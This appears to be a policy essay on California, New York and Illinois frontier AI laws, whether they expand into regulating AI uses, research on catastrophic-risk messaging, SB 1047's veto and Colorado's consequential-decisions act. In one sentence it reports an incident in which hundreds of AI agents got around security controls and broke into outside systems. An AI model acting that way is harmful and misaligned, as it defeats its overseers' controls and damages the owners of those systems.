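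The attorney general is a more promising target for the union, because he or she can sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. To please the union, an attorney general could look for a promise in the framework that the developer had broken, perhaps about cybersecurity, and threaten to sue unless it made concessions on the tutor. This is close to the letter and lawsuit in Ball's story, and SB 53 doesn't prevent it. But attorneys general can already sue companies under consumer-protection law, which is a far more direct way to act against a bad tutor.

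New York comes closest to the regulator Ball described. Its new office only administers the RAISE Act, and the large developers fund it. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, and the act gives examples without limiting the office to them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad.

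If the union went to this office instead, the office could not use that clause to order the tutor off the market, because the clause is about information. It might try to make developers report how many children take lessons from their models. But any such rule has to fit the "underlying purpose" of the act, and the legislature's findings are mostly about catastrophic risk. A developer would probably sue and have a good case, although "safety" is vague and the legislature also declared in its findings an intent to create more transparency. This reporting duty is about as far as the office could go toward regulating uses without new legislation.

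Illinois gives its emergency management agency less discretion than New York gives its office, but both states require large developers to register and pay before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a license, except that neither act lists any ground for refusing a developer who files the form and pays. A later legislature could add conditions, including conditions on how models are used.

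The enacted laws also rule out the shortcut to broader regulation that Ball found in SB 1047. The threshold of 10^26 operations is in the statutes, so officials can't lower it. A hospital chain also doesn't become a frontier developer in California or New York by fine-tuning someone else's model, because both states count only the compute that the developer itself used or intends to use. Illinois's definition is worded differently but probably has the same effect.

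All three laws do mention uses in one place, where they require the report on each new model to list its intended uses. A Colorado official could start with this report when trying to show that a developer had marketed its model for hiring and so had duties under that state's act. The frontier law would then help to enforce a use-based law, even though no one had extended the frontier law to regulate uses.

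### More duties for the same developers

A legislature can expand a frontier law by requiring more of the developers it already covers, or by extending it to the employers, schools and hospitals that use their models. So far, states have only required more of developers.

The clearest case is Illinois, where a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and disclosure duties, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a shift away from relying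 on companies' own accounts of what they do.

Frontier laws can grow as one state copies another's and adds to it, so watching only for amendments to California's SB 53 would miss some of the growth. New York copied most of California's text, shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and added registration, fees and a rulemaking office. Illinois kept much of that in a new law and added an audit requirement. A large developer will probably write one safety framework for all three states, so the Illinois auditor will in effect be checking the document that California requires.

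Ball's 2025 prediction has therefore held up fairly well, though the audit still measures a developer against the developer's own plan. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no state yet sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

California may be about to go further. On September 18, 2026, according to Moses, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors embedded in the companies, wider incident reporting and kill switches. The passage that had bothered Ball a year earlier, which legislators had left out of SB 53, was also about shutting down models.

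On December 7, legislators introduced several bills on frontier AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorsed two of them. He wrote that AB 1, which the speaker of the Assembly co-authored, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". SB 27 would regulate developers directly. It would limit the share of compute they can spend on AI research and development, make them wait before using new models for that research, and possibly cap how fast capabilities advance. The government would adjust these limits over time. Mowshowitz said he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier. Both are still bills, and SB 27 in particular may change a great deal or fail.

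These additions come from people worried about catastrophes, who are making laws on catastrophes stricter. That gives little support to Ball's prediction that doctors or teachers will turn those laws into protection for their jobs. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar, Capitol News Illinois reported. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) linked the mood behind California's new bills to falling public trust and to an incident in which hundreds of AI agents got around security controls and broke into outside systems.

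Supporters of frontier laws also did not promise that the laws would stay the same. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller companies' models come to pose catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law's first year, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies. John Bailey's October 2026 comparison of the three laws for AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A company that supports a frontier law should expect its duties to grow, whether or not its customers' uses of AI are regulated.

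Tougher duties on developers threaten businesses that merely use AI much less than extending the law to uses would, but developers may pass on the cost of audits. A law like SB 27 would also delay better models for every hospital and school, though it would not require any paperwork from them.

Demand for rules on AI uses continues separately from frontier laws. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not do it alone. Legislators who accept this can leave the frontier law as it is and turn to the regulators of medicine, insurance or banking, who already know those industries.

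### Auditors for any AI system

SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, comes closer to regulating uses than any of the three frontier laws. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency can then designate auditors that meet the criteria, and must have procedures for suspending them. The final law omits a new state commission that an older draft would have created to oversee AI development. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, but the summary above it describes the older draft.

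The act applies to any "AI system or model", with no threshold for compute or revenue. It defines an audit as a check on the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. California law now includes SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, so an employer could hire one of these auditors to examine the software it uses to discipline workers, just as a frontier developer could hire one to examine its safety framework.

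The act expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029 but does not require companies to use them either.

Companies that use AI still face some pressure to get audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant's audit to a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Lawyers may start asking why a company didn't have one, and cautious employers may treat an audit as a requirement for using AI. Whether this happens will depend on courts and insurers, and no company can use a designated auditor until the agency has set its criteria.

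SB 813 is a doubtful example of drift. It isn't an amendment to SB 53, and McNerney, who wrote it, introduced a separate bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, to regulate firing and discipline. But SB 813 does make later use-based rules easier to write. A legislator who wanted yearly audits of hiring software would previously have had to define an auditor, deal with conflicts of interest and find an agency to supervise the audits. Now a sentence requiring an audit by a designated organization might be enough. SB 813 makes it easier to require Illinois-style audits of frontier developers for the same reason.

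### What makes drift easier or harder

A closed definition of harm is probably the strongest protection against extension to uses. All three laws set the thresholds for deaths and dollar damage in the statute, so an official who wants to reach biased hiring has to ask the legislature for a different law. California's Department of Technology gives yearly advice on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not on the definition of catastrophic risk. Officials in New York and Illinois can use their yearly reports to recommend any change, including an extension to uses.

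Thresholds are harder to get right, because one that officials cannot change will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. A large bank that trains its own general-purpose model could then have the same duties as OpenAI. As a compromise, California has experts advise on the threshold but leaves the decision to legislators. The department has to aim for a definition that fits models at the frontier, so it could well advise raising the threshold, which would narrow the law's coverage.

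Ball's 2024 story depends heavily on who runs the law. California gave the work to existing offices with plenty of other duties, and SB 53 charges developers no fees. New York created an office with a single task and charges developers fees to cover its cost. Legislators therefore have less reason to threaten the office's budget, which is one of the pressures in Ball's story, but they can also let the office grow without finding the money elsewhere. The office sits inside a department that already supervises banks and insurers, both of which use AI to make decisions about customers. Staff with expertise in frontier models could influence how the department treats those decisions, although the department would be acting under banking and insurance law and would not need the RAISE Act.

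Limits on who can sue also make it harder for a frontier law to grow into regulation of uses. A comment under Ball's 2024 essay compared the danger to CEQA, California's environmental review law, which people have used to argue that noise from students is a form of pollution. Private lawsuits did much to broaden that law. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly deny the public any right to sue over violations. Employees in California can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting dangers, but that right doesn't cover someone with a complaint about an AI tutor. SB 53 does instruct courts to interpret it liberally, which might help an ambitious attorney general extend it slightly.

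A more rigid law also has a drawback for people who want protection from AI's everyday harms. The limits that keep a frontier regulator out of schools would still apply if it discovered a serious problem there. New York's office and the agencies in California and Illinois may pass incident reports to other parts of government, but the reports concern catastrophes. An official who came across evidence of biased grading would have to persuade another agency to act under another law.

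These laws are too new to provide much evidence. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first yearly reports under it are due in January 2027. New York's office gets its powers on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later. Ball was writing about ten or twenty years, so the fact that no law had been extended to uses by December 2026 is only weak evidence against him. Regulation might also spread to uses without any change to a statute. A developer that wanted to stay on good terms with New York's office could drop a tutoring product after a phone call, and outsiders might never find out. The best early evidence will be whether the office's first set of rules requires anything of developers that is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

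## Does concern about catastrophic risk reduce support for rules on everyday harms?

A narrow frontier law does not help the rejected applicant in Denver, who needs a different law. Some supporters of such a law think alarm about catastrophes makes it harder to pass. They were making this diversion argument before any American state had a frontier law.

### The case against talking about extinction

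In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, four researchers known for a 2021 paper criticizing large language models replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and spreading synthetic media. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them accountable for what their products produce.

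Most of those duties would fall on developers, so a frontier law could in principle include some of them. Gebru and her colleagues disagreed with the letter mainly about which harms laws should address.

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, sees a corporate motive for focusing on futuristic risks. In AI Now's *AI Isn't Omnipotent. It's Janky*, she argued that these risks distract from regulation today, which is what "really scares these companies". In AI Now's *Sam Altman Sells Superintelligent Sunshine as Protestors Call for AGI Pause*, her colleague Sarah Myers West said that people like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "position accountability right out into the future". She would rather discuss faulty predictive policing and racially biased facial recognition.

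Critics often cite Altman's conduct in 2023. He suggested that the European Union's planned rules might force OpenAI to leave Europe, and soon afterward he signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* points out that the EU rules dealt with present concerns such as copyright, privacy and police uses of AI. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who held off regulation by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies hold it off by flooding public debate with possible future risks.

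The diversion argument, like the shield argument, implies that there will be fewer rules on AI uses after a frontier law passes, but Kak and West would see that outcome as leaving people unprotected.

Several steps in the distraction argument need evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes one version, in which talk of extinction raises hype and investment, which then distract from current harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the talk of extinction. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

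Volunteers who helped write the extinction statement replied in TIME that most of its signatories were academics who did not work for industry. That answers the charge that the statement was a corporate ploy, but a warning can take up just as much of legislators' time when it is sincere.

Concern about catastrophes might also divert money from work on everyday harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. But that money was diverted only if the funder would otherwise have spent it on problems such as biased hiring software.

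### What frightening headlines do to everyday worries

The argument's claim about the public is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

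Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because testing many hypotheses makes chance findings more likely. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

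| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

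Six of these seven numbers are positive, though only the first is significant. If frightening headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers should be negative. The one negative number is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which just missed significance in the second experiment and did not recur in the larger third one. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

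Reading five headlines in these experiments only weakly approximates years of news coverage. The control group read nothing, so some of the measured effect may come from reading any news about AI. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas legislators with limited session time have to choose which risks to address.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), reads the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as a test of whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

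Other experiments also suggest that fear of extinction doesn't crowd out everyday worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships, and that campaigns built on extinction have failed to mobilize people for long. Several of them work for advocacy groups, which want messages that work and so have little reason to play down an effective one.

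Alarm about an everyday harm from AI can also raise demand for rules far broader than that harm would justify. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), support for a complete stop to AI development and use was 38 percent among participants who were told about deceptive uses of AI in elections, compared with 29 percent in the control group.

### Worry after a law has passed

Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about AI, while the shield argument and much of the diversion argument are about what happens after a legislature acts. After SB 53 passed, a voter might still worry about biased hiring software but feel less need for another law because they think the state has dealt with AI. Questions about worry would not detect this change. Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment did ask about support for AI policies, but they report no result for that question in the main text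 of their article, and none of the headlines was about a new law.

Political scientists have a model of how policy affects the demand for more of it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, developed it to explain Americans' views on government spending. Let P* be the amount of policy the public wants and P the amount it thinks it has. The demand for more is then

R = P* − P.

In the thermostatic model of public opinion, public demand for further government action falls as government does more, much as a heater switches off when the room is warm. *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, used the model to explain why voters seem to turn against activist governments even when their underlying values have not changed.

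Suppose that on a hypothetical 100-point scale the public wants 60 points of AI regulation and thinks it has 20, so that R is 40. A frontier law that voters count as five points of regulation would reduce R only to 35. If only one voter in five hears of the law, the average reduction is one point. A scandal that raised P*, the amount of regulation the public wants, by ten points would far outweigh that reduction.

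The model does not support the vacuum argument as Hammond and Mowshowitz made it in 2024. A veto does not change P, so it should not change R either. Demand for regulation would rise only if the fight over the bill itself raised it, perhaps by teaching people about the risks.

The shield argument holds only if voters notice the frontier law. Wlezien's model works best where policy is clear and prominent, and AI law is often neither. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analyzes a 2023 German survey, cites early evidence that public awareness of the EU's AI Act was uneven. The AI Act was much more prominent than SB 53.

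For a frontier law to reduce support for rules on everyday harms, voters must also treat AI regulation as one subject. If they consider catastrophes and unfair treatment separately, the law will reduce only their demand for rules on catastrophes. A survey from December 2025 gives some evidence that they treat AI regulation as one subject. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. People chose proposals that put safety before innovation 12 percentage points more often than the reverse, and this preference was about equally strong for all three uses. But their views on who should have control differed by use. They preferred government to company control in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference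 in the workplace, which includes hiring software.

The survey gives another reason to doubt that the thermostatic model applies. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue that the model fits issues that divide the parties, while opinion on nonpartisan issues follows a different pattern. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI. However, the issue may be becoming more partisan in the United States. In the control group of one of the election experiments, 39 percent of Republicans supported a ban on AI, compared with 28 percent of Democrats.

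### When a mild policy weakens support for a stronger one

Climate policy provides the best evidence that a cheap measure can reduce support for a costly one. In 2019 the behavioral scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. They asked one group of online participants whether they would introduce the tax or do nothing. Another group could also choose a "nudge" that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, with 201 people, support for the tax was 70 percent without the nudge option and 55 percent with it.

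The effect was smaller when the experiment was repeated with more people. Support for the tax fell from 72 to 63 percent, narrowly missing statistical significance. When the description stressed that the tax would raise household bills, support fell from 46 to 38 percent, which was also not significant. Later experiments found larger drops. Among participants who decided on the nudge before the tax, 43 percent backed the tax, compared with 61 percent of those who decided on the tax first. Among alumni of a public policy school, many of whom had worked on policy, support was 59 percent when the nudge came first and 76 percent when the tax did.

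Their second experiment is the most relevant to AI. A green-energy nudge cut support for the carbon tax from 45 to 26 percent, but a nudge about retirement savings left it at 44 percent. Support fell sharply only when the nudge addressed the same problem as the tax. So the effect of a frontier law may depend on whether voters see bioweapons and biased hiring as one AI problem or as two separate problems.

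The drop also disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve. Supporters of a hiring law could similarly point out that SB 53 gives job applicants no rights. They might win support more easily than supporters of a carbon tax, because most voters would not expect to pay for a hiring law.

A frontier law also resembles a voluntary industry program, since developers write their own safety frameworks. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that even modest voluntary programs reduced demand for environmental law among voters, activists and government officials, particularly when every company in the industry took part. Malhotra (2019) summarized simulations in which supporters of strict regulation prevailed 68 percent of the time if companies did nothing, 16 percent if the whole industry adopted weak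 measures, and 4 percent if it added strong ones.

This is better evidence for the shield argument than the climate nudges, because officials and activists have more influence over legislation than the average voter. It is hard to apply to AI, though, because people may disagree about how much SB 53 covers. It applies to all the largest developers, so it may look like action by the whole AI industry, but a union worried about hiring software would see that it covers none of the employers who use it.

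Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that company announcements of changes in practice, like those about cage-free eggs, could increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics. One possible reason is that the announcements alert people to a problem they had ignored. A frontier law might likewise persuade some voters that AI is dangerous enough to need more rules.

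An actual law had a similar effect in England, which introduced a five-pence charge for plastic bags in October 2015. Thomas, Sautkina and colleagues (2019), in *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior*, surveyed the same people before the charge and twice afterwards. For each extra point of support (on a five-point scale) a person gave the bag charge a month after it began, support for a charge on plastic bottles rose by 0.23 points and support for one on heavy packaging by 0.22. Support for higher fuel duty hardly changed. The links for bottles and packaging were almost as strong after six months.

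These figures are correlations, and news about plastic waste may have increased support for all three plastic charges. But as in the carbon-tax experiments, the effect was limited to policies on the same subject. If people think about AI in this way, popular frontier laws would build support for tougher duties on developers, as in Illinois, but have little effect on support for rules on AI in hiring.

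### The missing experiment

None of this research tests whether people still want a law on uses after learning that a frontier law has passed. An experiment could do so at modest cost. Researchers would tell a random half of respondents, in a few neutral sentences, that their state now requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, which is true in California, New York and Illinois. The other half would read about an unrelated new law. Everyone would then say whether they supported a law requiring employers to disclose their use of hiring algorithms, explain rejections and offer human review.

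A few more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One group could read about the same frontier law as a proposal under debate, which would separate the effect of learning that the state has acted from the effect of thinking about catastrophes. Another could read that the governor had vetoed it. Researchers could also describe a narrowly drafted hiring law to some people and a broad one to others.

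| Position | Support for a hiring law after news that a frontier law passed | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Lower, especially for the sprawling version | Much the same support after a veto as with no news |
| Vacuum | Lower or unchanged | Higher support for the sprawling version after a veto than with no news |
| Drift | No clear prediction | More people want the frontier regulator to police hiring software |
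| Diversion | Lower, even for the tightly drafted version | Hiring ranks lower among the AI problems people want solved |
| Independence | Unchanged | Unchanged after a veto too |

The sample would have to be fairly large. If 60 percent of people support the hiring law, detecting a fall to 55 percent takes about 1,500 respondents in each group, assuming the usual 80 percent chance of finding a real effect of that size. A study with 200 people could easily miss it, making the evidence for the independence view seem stronger than it is.

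Even a large effect among voters might not change what legislatures do. California's unions won most of their 2026 AI bills by bargaining with the governor, and a five-point drop in the polls would probably not have stopped them. Researchers should therefore also ask legislators, their staff and union officials the same questions, as Malhotra and his colleagues did with activists and officials. These respondents already know which laws have passed, so telling them about SB 53 would have little effect. Researchers could instead describe an imaginary state and ask respondents which bill they would work on next.

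## What followed California's veto of SB 1047?

If the vacuum argument is right, broader AI bills should gain support when a narrow frontier bill fails. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, is a good test because the bill had passed both houses of the legislature. Broad bills on AI uses multiplied in other states over the following months, but they copied a law that Colorado had enacted before the veto, and most of them failed.

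### What SB 1047 required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also applied to fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, have a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance. An outside auditor would have checked compliance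 every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included comparable damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

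Newsom (2024) gave two main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. The bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or handled critical decisions or sensitive data, so it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. It also left out smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public "a false sense of security". A bill that met both objections would have covered more models and regulated their uses, making it far broader than SB 1047. Mowshowitz pointed out in thezvi that Newsom faulted the bill for exempting small developers weeks after warning about its chilling effect on them.

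Yet Newsom remained open to frontier regulation. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), published the same day, named three academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help lead a study of frontier models and their risks. It also committed him to working with the legislature on the subject in its next session. Supporters of a narrow law therefore had a reason to try again before joining a campaign for a broad one.

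### The AI bills he signed

Newsom announced that he had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days, but his announcement listed 18. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* also counts 18. Four deal with sexual deepfakes or AI-made images of child abuse, three with election material, and two with digital replicas of performers or the dead. Two concern health care. One, SB 1120, requires health insurers that use AI to review treatment requests to consider the patient's own clinical history, and forbids the software from replacing a health care provider's decision. Two more require developers to publish information about their training data or provide tools for identifying AI-generated content. The other five cover schools, legal definitions and the state's own use of AI.

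Most of these laws regulate a single use or a single harm. None requires employers, lenders and landlords in general to assess the software they use to make decisions. The veto cannot have produced these laws, because the legislature had sent Newsom all 18 before he rejected SB 1047, and he had signed 14 of them before the announcement. A broader bill on automated decisions, AB 2930, had already failed in the legislature at the end of August.

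### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado enacted the broad law that worried opponents of use-based rules. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, more than four months before the California veto (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). All nine of its sponsors were Democrats.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) bases its duties on "consequential decisions", which materially affect whether, or on what terms, someone gets any of eight things: education, a job, a loan or other financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help. An AI system is "high-risk", whatever the size of its model, if it makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in one. To count as a substantial factor, the system's output only has to assist the decision and be capable of changing the result.

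Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact, including cases where a system unintentionally disadvantages a protected group. Developers had to give their customers documentation on the system's training data, limits and testing. Deployers had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any major modification. Deployers also had to tell people about the system in advance, give reasons for an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal.

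The paperwork mattered because if the attorney general sued a company that had met the act's documentation and other requirements, the court would presume that the company had taken reasonable care.

The civil-rights case for this design starts with the risk that such systems learn discrimination from their training data. Ball, a critic, sets out a version of it in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*. A bank might train a program on its past loans to predict who will repay. Those records reflect a long history of discrimination. Until 1974, for example, an American lender could refuse a woman who had no male co-signer. The program can reproduce that discrimination even if no one at the bank intends it.

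Discrimination law already prohibits the result, but someone has to discover it. Suppose the program approves 60 percent of men and 48 percent of women with similar finances. A woman it rejects sees only her own refusal, so she can't find the gap. The bank has all the applications and could find the gap before lending any money based on the program's recommendations. Supporters of impact assessments want the law to require the bank to check. Ball called this reasoning "by no means wholly unsound" for banks, which regulators already watch closely and which spend months introducing such systems anyway.

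### A dental practice with a chatbot

Ball thought the same duties made almost no sense for general-purpose models, and in late 2024 he illustrated this with a small dental practice. Its owner gives a new OpenAI model some routine forms and a few mock patient records. Within 15 seconds, the model has completed the forms and designed a system that could cut paperwork time by 80 percent. Over the next 45 seconds, without being asked, it uses the practice's patient records to predict each patient's future dental needs and builds a pricing model projected to raise revenue by 11 to 14 percent.

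The owner then has to ask whether using all this could materially affect the provision or cost of care for any protected group. Ball thinks the owner could hardly answer no, so she would have to write an impact assessment and a risk-management plan. The assessment must describe the system's purpose and intended uses, but she doesn't yet know what the model can do or how far she trusts it. Ball calls this a Catch-22, because the owner has to write the assessment before she can find out by using the model.

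His quotations come from Colorado's act, which supports only part of the story. Filling in forms and invoices doesn't involve decisions about anyone's care or its cost, and the act excludes systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", so the owner could have automated her paperwork without an assessment.

The act also exempts small deployers from the assessment, the risk-management program and a public statement about their systems. To qualify, a business must have fewer than 50 full-time employees, use the system as the developer intended, and not train it on the business's own data. It must also pass on to consumers any comparable assessment the developer has supplied. A small dental practice that bought a ready-made tool for screening job applicants would usually qualify, though it would still have to give applicants notice, reasons and an appeal.

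Ball is right about the pricing model. If the owner used it to charge patients different amounts, it would affect the cost of health care, which the act covers. She would lose the small-business exemption because the model learned from her own patients' records, and probably also because OpenAI never offered its chatbot for setting dental fees.

Even then, the Catch-22 is weaker than it looks. The owner "deploys" a high-risk system only when she uses it in real decisions, and the act does not restrict testing before then, as long as it isn't done under real-world conditions. Trying out the model on mock records, as she does in Ball's story, should be safe. Her assessment would have to include only what she reasonably knew or could find out. She would keep it and give it to the attorney general within 90 days if he asked, rather than file it with the state as Ball implies.

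The table shows how Colorado's 2024 act and its 2026 replacement apply to four things the practice might do. It assumes the practice is subject to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, as most practices that bill insurers electronically are.

| Use of AI | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Completing forms and invoices | No assessment | A general notice to patients that the practice uses advanced technology |
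| Suggesting treatment for the dentist to approve | Probably no assessment, if the suggestion is not "high risk" | The same general notice |
| Setting individual prices with a model trained on patient records | Assessment, risk program, notice and appeal | The same general notice, with more disclosure if the tool decides who gets financial assistance |
| Ranking applicants for a receptionist's job with a ready-made hiring tool | Notice, reasons, correction and appeal, but usually no assessment | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |

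One reader replied to Ball that changing a business so much without understanding the system would be "totally crazy". The reader conceded that an impact assessment might be a particularly bad remedy, but still wanted some required checks. For example, if the model learned to charge older patients more, the patients and the dentist might not notice, which is the problem that supporters of assessments wanted to solve.

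Ball's argument is stronger for a dental chain with 200 employees, which would get no small-business exemption. He expected larger firms to respond by putting a central committee in charge of AI, avoiding changes to an approved plan, and monitoring how staff used chatbots. A chain could reduce the work by writing one assessment for a set of comparable systems, but its employees would still have less freedom to experiment. The 2024 act never took effect, so his prediction about how firms would behave was never tested.

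### From Colorado to Texas

In Hyperdimensional, Ball traced the design to a multistate working group of AI policymakers convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy nonprofit. Four members of the group's steering committee had written similar bills within about a year. Senator Robert Rodriguez's bill became law in Colorado. Michelle Maldonado's bill in Virginia failed in 2024, as did Senator James Maroney's in Connecticut after a veto threat. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, circulated a draft of the fourth, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA), in October 2024.

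Ball presents the Forum as the driving force behind the bills, but the Forum describes itself as a neutral facilitator. Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the process was open to the companies the bills would regulate.

The Texas draft repeats much of Colorado's act. Colorado requires an impact assessment to contain seven things. The Texas draft includes all seven, almost word for word, and adds an eighth, on cybersecurity. Colorado also exempts 18 technologies, such as calculators and spell-checkers, unless they help make a consequential decision. The Texas draft lists 16 of them in the same order, omitting only anti-fraud tools and video games.

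The Texas draft went further in other respects. It added food, water, electricity and transportation to the list of consequential decisions, and required new assessments twice a year. It also banned any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without consent, which Ball thought would outlaw every major language model. Capriglione revised the draft and filed it as HB 1709 in December. The Foundation for American Innovation republished Ball's comparison of that bill with SB 1047. Both bills relied on a duty of reasonable care, but SB 1047's duty covered enormous harms from models costing over $100 million, while HB 1709's covered any unlawful discrimination from models of any size. HB 1709 also created a state AI council that could issue binding standards for "ethical" AI.

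### Learning, imitation and competition

Political scientists who study policy diffusion distinguish several reasons why a law spreads from one state to another. When legislators learn from other states, they adopt a policy because they have seen it work, or avoid it because they have seen it fail. When they imitate, they copy a state they admire or resemble without waiting to see the policy's effects. When they compete, they respond to the economic effects of other states' laws, for example by keeping their own rules light to attract employers.

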